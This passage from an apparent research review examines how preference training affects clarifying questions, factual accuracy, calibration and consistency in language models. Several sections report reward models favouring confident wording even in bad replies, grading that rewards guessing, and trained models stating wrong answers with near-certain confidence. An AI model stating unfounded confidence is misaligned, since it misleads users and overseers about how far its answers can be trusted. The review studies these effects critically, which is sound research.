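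In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2025) added preference training. They began with a round of SFT similar to STaR-GATE's, then generated new conversations and used the best and worst for each request as a DPO pair, with separate losses for the questions and the final reply. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to the untrained model's 83% of the time, compared with 74% for STaR-GATE and 61% for DPO without the SFT.

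Preference training can improve a model that asks questions, although here it worked best after SFT. Removing the part of the training that contrasts good and bad questions lowered the win rate by about six points. This is a better guide to the effect of DPO than the nine-point lead over STaR-GATE, because the training data also changed between the two stages. The judge preferred the DPO-only model's replies 74% of the time when they came first and 49% when they came second, so Dou and Liu averaged the two.

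### Rewarding the whole conversation

Some questions pay off only several turns later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each reply according to how well the conversation was likely to turn out:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the model's reply, $f$ the simulated turns that follow and $g$ the user's goal. $R^*$ rewards the conversation for achieving the goal and for being engaging, in the opinion of an AI judge, and penalises it for the amount of text the user has to read and write. Asking a question therefore adds to the penalty, but the reward for engagement could offset this, and a model might earn that reward by asking unnecessary questions.

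GPT-4o-mini simulated users who wanted to write an article, get code or solve a mathematics problem. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B using several methods and compared the trained models with the original, which they tested with and without an instruction to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Original model | Told to ask | Trained with online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
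| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct solutions | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the better baseline. The baseline scores are low, so the gains are two to four points. The baselines also had no extra training on these tasks, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

An experiment on the article task separates the two better. Versions trained on rewards that considered only the immediate reply did worse than versions whose rewards covered future turns, even when the immediate reward used all the same criteria. A coding example shows why. A simulated user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply provided code that also made the text lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked about the user's requirements first.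 A judge of immediate helpfulness scored the code higher, while the reward that looked two or three turns ahead scored the question much higher.

The researchers then tested the model with 201 crowd workers, each of whom wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. It reduced the time by 15.6% compared with the version told to ask, which often asked unnecessary questions. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to ask questions people find worth answering, although one participant complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study provides little evidence about how someone with ten minutes to read a contract would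 react.

### Asking too often

Wu and colleagues also tested the coding version of CollabLLM on an unfamiliar task, in which it had to answer questions about a text or ask for clarification. Their results imply the following rates of asking.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 16.3% | 9.6% |
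| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification of ambiguous questions more than three times as often as the original model, but it also asked about clear ones nearly three times as often. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask, CollabLLM makes better choices only when at least a third of the questions it receives are ambiguous.

Sensitivity, the measure Laubrock used for telling human from AI texts, shows how well a model separates ambiguous from clear questions, regardless of how often it asks for clarification. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.3 for the original model and 0.7 for CollabLLM, so training did make it more selective. GPT-4o asks much less often than CollabLLM but also scores about 0.7, which suggests it separates the questions equally well. For such a model, a stronger incentive to ask may matter more than better judgement about ambiguity.

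REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has a language model work out each time whether a question is worthwhile, without training. The model lists several things the user might want and estimates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a few possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant could do after hearing them. The assistant asks only if the expected result, minus the burden on the user, is better than that of acting immediately. A-IPO also infers what the user wants, but REVOIR adds an estimate of how much checking would help.

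Earlier work often chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) used this approach to identify which of ten products a simulated shopper wanted. It did better after three yes-or-no questions than GPT-4 did after four of its own. But reducing uncertainty isn't always useful, because some details wouldn't change the reply, such as the day of the user's meeting. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions, two methods based on uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

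They also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, in which the assistant had to discover preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". One baseline was ReflectionDPO, a 2025 method that trains a model to ask questions that help it imitate an assistant that already knows the user's preferences. ReflectionDPO satisfied 44% of the preferences. When REVOIR's prompt included examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59% and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without those examples it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked. So training a model to ask is not obviously better than having it calculate when to ask, though REVOIR needs extra computation to simulate possible answers.

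The best number of questions also depends on whether the user can correct a wrong answer. When simulated users could, REVOIR asked fewer questions and the total number of questions and corrections fell, while both numbers rose with every other method.

More reasoning didn't help models ask for clarification. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little above the "low" setting for reasoning effort, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar trend in other reasoning models. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into the answers rather than into whether to ask.

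### How far simulated users can be trusted

Except for CollabLLM's crowd workers, the users in these experiments were language models that the researchers had given a target answer, a persona or a finished article to draw on. Real people, as Wu and colleagues note, sometimes start a conversation with only a vague idea of what they need. For example, someone who asks for a shorter contract may not know whether the other side would accept a summary. A question helps less if the user can't answer it, so these simulations probably overstate the benefit of asking.

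A simulated user can also give away too much. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, double-turn labels raised scores over single-turn labels by about seven points on unambiguous questions but by only 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous ones, where clarification should have helped most. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the meaning is clear. Another possibility is that the simulated users gave hints, because GPT-4 played them with access to the target answer. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply like "the singer from Liverpool" would pass that filter and still make the answer much easier to guess. If hints explain part of the gain, real users, who don't know the answer, would benefit less.

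A model may also adapt to the simulator it trained with. STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to 65% when a different model played the user, and to 62% with a third. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) found the same problem with people, in a game where a trained assistant sought information from its partner when uncertain. Ten people scored an average of 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, but the assistant did even better with the simulated partner from its training.

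Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulator against human annotators, who agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases about whether a user would accept an answer. This is some evidence that the simulator judges answers well, but weaker evidence about whether people would patiently reply to the questions. The researchers name tests with real users as an important next step.

### Whether preference training suppresses questions

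Preference training doesn't inherently suppress questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DPO with double-turn labels made all three models ask more often, even though ties went to direct answers. CollabLLM also asked far more often after DPO. Both results come from simulated conversations, but that matters less here because the claim is about what the training method can teach, not whether users benefit.

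A narrower claim is plausible but less certain: judging replies one at a time makes models ask fewer questions. It fits the rarer follow-ups in *Grounding Gaps* and the helpfulness judge who preferred code based on assumptions to a question. But the studies that varied how much of the later conversation the reward covered also changed other things or, as in CollabLLM's experiment with immediate rewards, measured the quality of the result rather than how often the model asked.

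A direct test would start with an SFT checkpoint and pairs of replies, one a direct answer and the other a clarifying question. People would label every pair twice, once after seeing only the two replies and once after answering the question and reading the model's next reply. Researchers would train one copy of the checkpoint on each set of labels, then test both copies on ambiguous and clear requests from real users. If the first copy asked less often than the SFT checkpoint when requests were ambiguous and the second asked more often, the cause would be that people judged the question before seeing what it led to. If both asked less often, users may dislike questions more than researchers assume.

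## Factual accuracy and confidence

A clarification question only helps when the user has the missing information. If a model summarizes a contract as requiring sixty days' notice when it requires thirty, asking the user a question would not have prevented the mistake. Preference training could contribute to such an error by damaging the model's knowledge or reading, or by making it more likely to state things without good grounds. It could also make the model sound more confident in its errors without changing how many it makes. Any of these effects can occur without the others, and studies that seem to disagree have often measured different ones.

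### What the model knows

According to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF Book course, RLHF had a reputation around 2023 as "just style transfer", an idea close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The evidence on knowledge mostly fits this view. Olmo 3 improved on short factual questions after DPO but had lost most of that gain by the final version.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after PPO. On science questions, Llama rose from 87.3% to 91.1% and Mistral from 88.2% to 89.0%. The largest change was on school mathematics problems, where Llama rose from 54.8% to 73.9% when it wrote out its reasoning but fell from 12.2% to 11.0% when it had to answer immediately. Llama's real gain was apparently in working through problems in writing, not in knowledge. Mistral hardly improved on these problems,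 with or without written reasoning.

Preference training can also make a model worse at using a text it is given. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 after SFT and 43.7 after plain RLHF. When the researchers mixed pretraining text into the RLHF stage, as they did for the final InstructGPT, the model scored 59.9. Strengthening the KL penalty instead, even to 100 times its usual size, didn't eliminate such losses in the smallest model.

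Part of the drop may come from wordier answers rather than wrong ones, since the SQuAD score falls when an answer contains words that aren't in the short reference. But a user who wants the notice period from a contract needs much the same kind of short answer.

### Compared with what?

When the task was to work from a supplied text, as in summarisation, labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's replies, compared with 41% for its base model, GPT-3. But Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) point out in *Would I Lie To You?* that the same study found more made-up information after RLHF than after SFT alone. SFT therefore reduced made-up information by more than these figures show, and RLHF reversed part of that reduction.

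The training instructions may help explain this. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when criteria conflicted in the training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from labelers who gave truthfulness lower priority than those who later checked replies for made-up information.

On general questions, the same models show nearly the opposite pattern. The 817 questions in TruthfulQA, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, invite answers based on common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues used trained grading models to score whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. In one version of the test, they prompted the model to give that reply unless it was completely certain. The table shows percentages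 for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Plain: true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Cautious: true | 43.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| Cautious: true and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

With the plain prompt, SFT greatly increased the share of true answers but barely increased the share of useful ones. RLHF raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 27% to about 70%, which is strong evidence for preference training.

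With the cautious prompt, InstructGPT gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with 15% for the SFT model and less than 6% for the RLHF version trained without pretraining text. The two RLHF versions differed in the added text, so that text is a likelier cause of InstructGPT's higher rate than the preferences. It may have pulled the model back towards GPT-3, which didn't follow the cautious instruction very well.

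The closed-text and TruthfulQA results may differ because they measure different mistakes. A judge who likes full answers might reward a summary for a detail that isn't in the source, yet easily reject a well-known myth.

### *More RLHF, More Trust?*

InstructGPT's data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran a similar one with open models and public data. They started from four base models: Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama with 7 billion. They used about 100,000 preference pairs from the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues analysed for sycophancy.

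The researchers first fine-tuned each base model on the preferred replies, then trained one copy of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO. They tested every stage on five measures of what they call trustworthiness.

| Measure | What the test counted | Average change from base model | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Negligible | None |
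| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 prejudiced statements | Up 150% | SFT |
| Ethics | Failure to call 983 wrong actions wrong | Down from 56.8% to about 39% | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices on TruthfulQA | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked it to protect | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Truthfulness dropped in all four models and with both methods. Li and colleagues report a 31% improvement in ethics, which matches the relative fall from 56.8% to 39%, so the 25% drop in truthfulness is presumably relative too. A drop of that size would take a model from, say, 32% correct to 24%, which is about what random guessing gets with four or five options per question (20% to 25%).

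This result is weaker evidence about preference training than the paper's title suggests, because SFT did most of the harm to truthfulness and learning from comparisons added relatively little. However, the two stages are harder to separate here than in other studies, since the SFT examples were the replies that judges had preferred, and something in those replies may well have harmed truthfulness.

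The test may also have measured more than truthfulness, because the model had to repeat the correct option in full. Li and colleagues report that the base models repeated one of the options 92 to 100% of the time, but they didn't check this for the later checkpoints. Those checkpoints were trained on chatty dialogue, so they may have been more likely to answer in their own words and be marked wrong.

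The stereotype and ethics results need similar care. Both tests asked yes-or-no questions. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a prejudiced statement, so "yes" counted against it. The ethics test asked whether an action was wrong, and since every action on the list was wrong, "yes" was always the right answer. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical, which is what the researchers found. They suggest sycophancy as an explanation for the first result, but it could explain the second just as well. Including some harmless actions in the ethics test would have shown whether the model was better at recognising wrong actions or just said yes more often.

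### Tracing the effect to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which training examples were responsible. The obvious method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this is far too expensive to do 100,000 times. They used influence functions instead, which estimate the result without retraining. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z'_j$, the influence is

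$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z'_j) = -\nabla L(z'_j)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which moving the model's parameters increases the loss on that example. If the two gradients point the same way, giving the training example more weight lowers the loss on the test example too. $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers used a published approximation and simplified the weight changes so that the approximation would apply.

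They used the ordinary text-prediction loss for SFT, the reward model's loss for PPO and the DPO loss for DPO. Each test example paired what the model wrote before a stage with what it wrote after, so a high score means that a training example pushed the model in the direction it moved during that stage.

The scores were broadly in line with the measured changes. They also mostly matched human judgment on examples the researchers picked out as looking harmful. The average score for truthfulness in the SFT stage of the largest Pythia model was only 0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1, because a few examples accounted for most of the effect.

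If that is right, developers could remove those few examples and keep the rest. But the researchers didn't test the estimates by removing the suspect examples and retraining the model. A high score also doesn't show that an example contains a falsehood, because a true but chatty reply could score high by pulling the model away from the required format.

TruthfulQA accuracy moved the other way in Leng and colleagues' Llama model, which is a further reason not to generalise. PPO raised accuracy from 41.1% to 46.5% when the model answered directly, but lowered it from 41.7% to 41.1% when the model reasoned first. The direction seems to depend on the data, the model and the form of the test. OpenAI told its labelers to consider truthfulness, whereas Li and colleagues describe public preference datasets as general-purpose, with no explicit attention to such qualities.

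The hallucination rates that companies publish in system cards for new models can't show how preference training affects factual accuracy, because they cover only the finished model and not the checkpoint just before preference training. A lower rate might also come from a search tool or from the model declining to answer more often.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose the model is 60% sure that the notice period is thirty days. It can state this flatly or admit that it isn't sure. A judge who doesn't open the contract gives the flat statement 1 and the admission 0.3. A judge who checks also gives 1 for a correct statement but −1 for a wrong one, so the statement is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If a share $c$ of judges check, the statement earns

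$$(1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot 0.2 = 1 - 0.8c$$

This exceeds 0.3 unless more than 87.5% of judges check. The scores are invented, but they illustrate how many judges would have to check before admitting ignorance became the better policy. In Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators did check, and they still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF.

Grading can reward guessing even when every judge knows the right answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking a hard exam. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $p$, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate partly because developers optimise them to score well under these rules.

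On TruthfulQA with the cautious prompt, 15% of the SFT model's answers were false, compared with 56% of GPT-3's. But only 20.6% of the SFT model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 24.2% of GPT-3's, so it would rank below GPT-3 on a leaderboard that counted only those answers.

Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores its main benchmarks, because an extra hallucination test would do little while the leaderboards everyone watches still reward guessing. One way is to subtract $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive only when

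$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer only if its answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. The penalty would help only if the model can estimate that probability well. It also doesn't change how preference judges rate answers, since new benchmark rules don't make the judges check them against source documents such as contracts.

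### How preference training affects calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about contracts before and after some further training that harms its calibration.

| Stage | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 points |
| Before | 95% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 25 points |
| After | 95% | 100 | 65 (65%) | 30 points |

The model gets 65 answers right both times. Researchers usually summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it rises from 12.5 to 30 points. The user also can no longer treat lower confidence as a sign that an answer is more likely to be wrong.

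*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared how well the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 matched their accuracy on medical exam questions. When the models gave about 96% probability to their chosen answers, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%, though the two models differ in far more than their preference training.

Comparisons between training stages suggest that preference training worsens calibration. Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as early evidence that RLHF leaves models overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base model Mistral 7B, an SFT version of it, and a DPO version made from the SFT version. The study groups answers by meaning when it measures the model's probabilities, so "thirty days" and "a month's notice, i.e. 30 days" count as the same answer. The base and SFT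 versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

The proposed explanation is mathematical. Pretraining and SFT use what statisticians call a proper loss, one that a model minimises by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, its favourite is right with probability $p$, and it gives the favourite probability $q$. Its expected loss is

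$$-\,p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest when $q = p$, so if the favourite is right 60% of the time, the model does best by giving it a probability of 60%.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its favourite is correct with probability $p$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, giving the favourite with probability $q$ earns an expected reward of $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. For any $p$ above one half, this keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1, and the KL penalty only slows the rise. When $p$ is 0.6, the favourite earns 0.2 more than the alternative on average. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the favourite by $e^2$ and raises its probability from 60% to 92%. The favourite is still correct on 60% of such questions, provided the model can't tell which ones they are.

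In this example, the judge recognises every correct answer, so better judges wouldn't solve the problem. The method itself sharpens probabilities.

Li and colleagues saw the same narrowing in their own models. They measured the perplexity of each model's own text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens at each step. On average, it fell from 6.7 in the base models to 6.3 after SFT and 6.1 after PPO or DPO. But most of the fall came from SFT, which left Mistral fairly well calibrated, so narrower output isn't always miscalibrated. Output should also narrow when a model learns the correct answer.

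Losing some calibration may even be worthwhile. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well will sometimes generate falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. For example, a base model with no information about someone's birthday can be calibrated by spreading its probability over all 365 days, but whichever day it writes is almost certainly wrong. Training it to say "I don't know" would make it a better assistant, though worse at predicting text. According to the paper, developers increasingly use post-training to reduce hallucination even though this makes models less calibrated.

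### Rewarding a confident tone

Most users never see a model's probabilities, only its wording, such as whether it writes "the notice period is thirty days" or "I think it's thirty days, but check clause 9". Leng and colleagues therefore studied stated confidence by asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer to a set of common-sense questions. The scores of two SFT models were fairly spread out, while those of their preference-trained versions, one made with PPO and one with DPO, clustered near the top of the scale.

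To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected replies and added a line with a random confidence score to each reply. When they gave a reward model two copies of the same reply, one with a score of 7 to 10 and one with 0 to 3, it consistently rated the confident copy higher, even if judges had rejected the reply. When they attached the high score to the rejected reply and the low score to the preferred one, the reward model rated the rejected reply higher much more often than before.

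Preference datasets rarely contain replies that end with a line like "Confidence: 9", so the reward models' preference for such lines presumably came from ordinary wording that sounds sure of itself. Preferring confidence in good replies is reasonable, but the reward models also preferred it in bad ones, which is a fault.

Standard PPO raised calibration error in six of the 12 comparisons I count in Leng and colleagues' results and lowered it in the other six, although they say it made calibration worse. The comparisons cover two models, three datasets, and answers with and without written reasoning.

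Changes in accuracy explain the disagreement. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average stated confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error and the accuracy gives the average confidence. By this calculation, PPO raised average confidence in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.4 and 1.5 points. In half of them, accuracy rose by more than confidence did, so the calibration error fell.

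The effect was much larger when the models had to state their confidence during training. The table covers Llama's direct answers to the common-sense questions. AUC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence (implied) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
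| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence requests, same reward model | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 81.6% | 0.58 |

In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score, and the ordinary reward model graded the responses. Llama learned to give near-certain confidence scores for almost everything, and the scores no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence in the study that the reward model's bias causes overconfidence.

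The last two rows are the researchers' remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model on replies with added confidence scores, so that it favours high confidence in preferred replies and low confidence in rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence score from the reply, computes the reward $\hat r$ for what is left, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

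$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains another 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90%. A reply that scores one point below average loses another 0.8 at the same confidence, but gains 0.6 if its stated confidence is 20%.

Both remedies reduced calibration error with negligible loss of accuracy, and an extension to DPO gave similar results. But AUC hardly changed or fell slightly. On these questions, the models had learned to express less confidence in general, and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. A user would be less misled overall but no better able to tell which answers to check.

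Neither remedy uses correct answers, which makes both easier to apply but also limits them. They train the model to express confidence when the reward model scores its reply highly. If the reward model gives a high score to the polished summary with the wrong notice period, PPO-C rewards the model for expressing high confidence in that summary.

### Putting facts into the reward

Developers can avoid this by checking the claims in several replies to the same prompt, marking the most accurate reply as preferred, and running DPO as usual. DPO does not require the preferences to come from someone's impression of the replies.

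Factual claims are slow to check. A program can verify a sum in a moment, but someone has to look up the claims in a biography. An ordinary reward model could score the claims instead, but it may lack the facts needed to judge them and may give a plausible invention a high score.

*Features as Rewards*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a cheaper signal. Researchers there had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, write long factual answers, and used Gemini 2.5 with web search to label the claims as true or false. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict those labels. The probes predicted them well, so Gemma's internal state carries information about which of its claims are false, even as it makes them.

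That doesn't mean Gemma has the right answer. A probe might detect little more than that the subject is unfamiliar to the model. Goodfire suggests several reasons why the model doesn't use this information. Training may have rewarded fluent, confident invention, or the model may not reliably distinguish tasks that call for facts from those that call for fiction. The parts of the network that check a fact may also be poorly connected to the parts that state it.

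In Goodfire's system, one probe finds the factual claims in a reply and another flags those that are probably false. Gemma then immediately writes a correction or retraction, and further probes grade it to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training can't raise the reward by altering the internal states they read. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

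The company reports 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test prompts in fields such as medicine, law and history, with no loss on standard benchmarks. This figure is for the whole system, which drafts 32 versions of each correction and keeps the best. Only 10 points of the reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserted corrections preventing errors later in the reply, since a model that has just corrected a date is less likely to rely on the wrong one. The remaining 12.5 came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

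Much of this didn't need the training. The untrained model, given the same prompts for inline corrections, showed a 24.9% reduction, counting only the effect on later text. So the study is better evidence for monitoring a model as it writes than for changing its behavior through rewards. The method also isn't preference training in the strict sense, because nobody compares replies. But a developer could use the same probes to choose the preferred reply in each DPO pair, then measure how many false claims the trained model makes without monitoring.

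A retraction counts as a success in these figures even though it leaves the user without an answer. For the contract summary, that would still be an improvement, because a user warned that the notice period may be wrong is more likely to check the clause than one told confidently that it is sixty days.

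## Consistency across wordings, turns and samples

A user who doubts the notice period may ask about it in different words, challenge the answer, or run the same prompt again. If the model answers thirty days once and sixty days the next time, at least one answer is wrong, and the user can't tell which without checking the contract.

Consistency is also partly a test of understanding. A model that understands what a user wants should respond similarly when the same request is worded differently, and should change its response when the user wants something else. A model that summarised every document would meet the first condition but fail users who wanted a shorter version of a contract that they could sign.

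### Separating intention from wording

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn these two conditions into a measurement. They ask a model questions whose answers are numbers, use several wordings for each question, and repeat each prompt many times. They then split the variance of the answers $v$ into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intention}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{residual}}$$

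Here $I$ is the intention and $p$ is a prompt that expresses it. The first part measures how much the average answer changes when the intention changes, and the second measures how much it changes when only the wording does. The residual measures how much answers to the same prompt vary. Dividing each part by the total gives shares that add up to one.

Suppose two models estimate how many hours a lawyer would need to review a contract. Each model gets the question in two wordings for both a long contract and a short one. It always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so there is no residual.

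| Model | Long contract, two wordings | Short contract, two wordings | Share due to intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 6 | 3 and 1 | 86% |
| B | 9 and 4 | 6 and 1 | 26% |

Model A averages 7 hours for the long contract and 2 for the short one. Both averages are 2.5 hours from the overall mean of 4.5, so the variance due to intention is 6.25. Each answer is 1 hour from the average for its contract, so the variance due to wording is 1. Intention therefore accounts for 86% of the total variance of 7.25. Model B's averages are 6.5 and 3.5 hours, so its variance due to intention is 2.25. Its variance due to wording is 6.25, so its estimate depends more on how someone asks than on which contract they have.

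In the real experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote estimation questions on subjects such as transport, personal finance and health. Changing a detail, such as a person's income, produced 12 intentions per question. To get ten wordings, the researchers translated each question through a chain of languages and back into English, then removed versions whose meaning had changed. Five models gave almost 1.8 million answers.

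Intention accounted for roughly 20% of the variance in the responses of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and for around 50% in those of Llama 70B, Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B. Most of the variance in the two small models was residual. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, which Kunievsky and Evans interpret as overfitting to the text of the prompt.

This makes it hard to summarise a model in one number. If intention explains 20% of the variance in a small model's answers and wording explains, say, 5%, intention accounts for 80% of the variance that the prompt explains. For a larger model with 50% and 25%, that figure is only 67%, although its answers follow the user's purpose much more closely. The researchers therefore take the harmonic mean of this figure and intention's share of the total variance, which gives 0.32 for the small model and 0.57 for the large one.

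None of the comparisons covers different training stages. Gemma 12B did about as well as a Llama model almost six times its size, and Kunievsky and Evans think that training recipes may partly explain this, but the two families also differ in pretraining. Running the test on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model would be straightforward, but the shares would need careful interpretation because the intention share can rise when only the residual falls. Suppose intention, wording and residual contribute variances of 2, 1 and 5 before preference training. If training only made repeated answers more alike and cut the residual to 1, the intention share would double from 25% to 50%, even though the model's average answers hadn't changed.

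The test also requires fairly little understanding. Each prompt states the intention, so the model has to notice that the contract is longer, not work out something the user left unsaid. Nor does it have to respond sensibly. If Model A had its estimates backwards, with 8 and 6 hours for the short contract, its intention share would still be 86%. And because the definition gives every prompt exactly one intention, it doesn't cover requests like "Can you shorten this?", where the right response may be to ask a question.

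### The *Nature* study

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, examined consistency across wordings, accuracy, and whether models left questions unanswered. It covered 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten Llama models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience. The researchers compared base ("raw") models with "shaped-up" ones, which had been through some mixture of instruction tuning, training on human feedback and moderation.

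The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and transformed texts, for instance by rearranging a timetable. Each question came in 15 natural wordings. The researchers measured a question's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it, which they calibrated with help from survey participants. They classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

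The shaped-up models gave more correct answers, and all models did worse on questions that people find hard. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely trust the answers. No Llama model answered 60% of even the easiest questions correctly, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Errors on easy questions are a problem for users, because someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will reasonably expect it to add 3913 and 92 correctly.

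The shaped-up models also left far fewer questions unanswered, GPT-4 hardly any, but they gave wrong answers instead, so a larger share of all their responses was wrong. They generally did not become more likely to avoid answering as questions got harder. People asked to check the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were difficult. These checkers were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

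However, the "avoidant" category includes any output that isn't an answer, so a raw model that responds to a sum by writing out another sum is counted the same as one that writes "I don't know". The raw models' avoidance was typically of the first kind, while the shaped-up models more often explained that they couldn't answer. Part of the fall in avoidance therefore comes from models learning to answer questions, which was the purpose of the training, but a plausible wrong number is still worse for a user than obvious nonsense.

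To measure stability across wordings, Zhou and colleagues picked a question and a wording at random, then checked whether the result stayed the same under another wording:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{correct again} \mid \text{correct}) + P(\text{not correct again} \mid \text{not correct})\Big)$$

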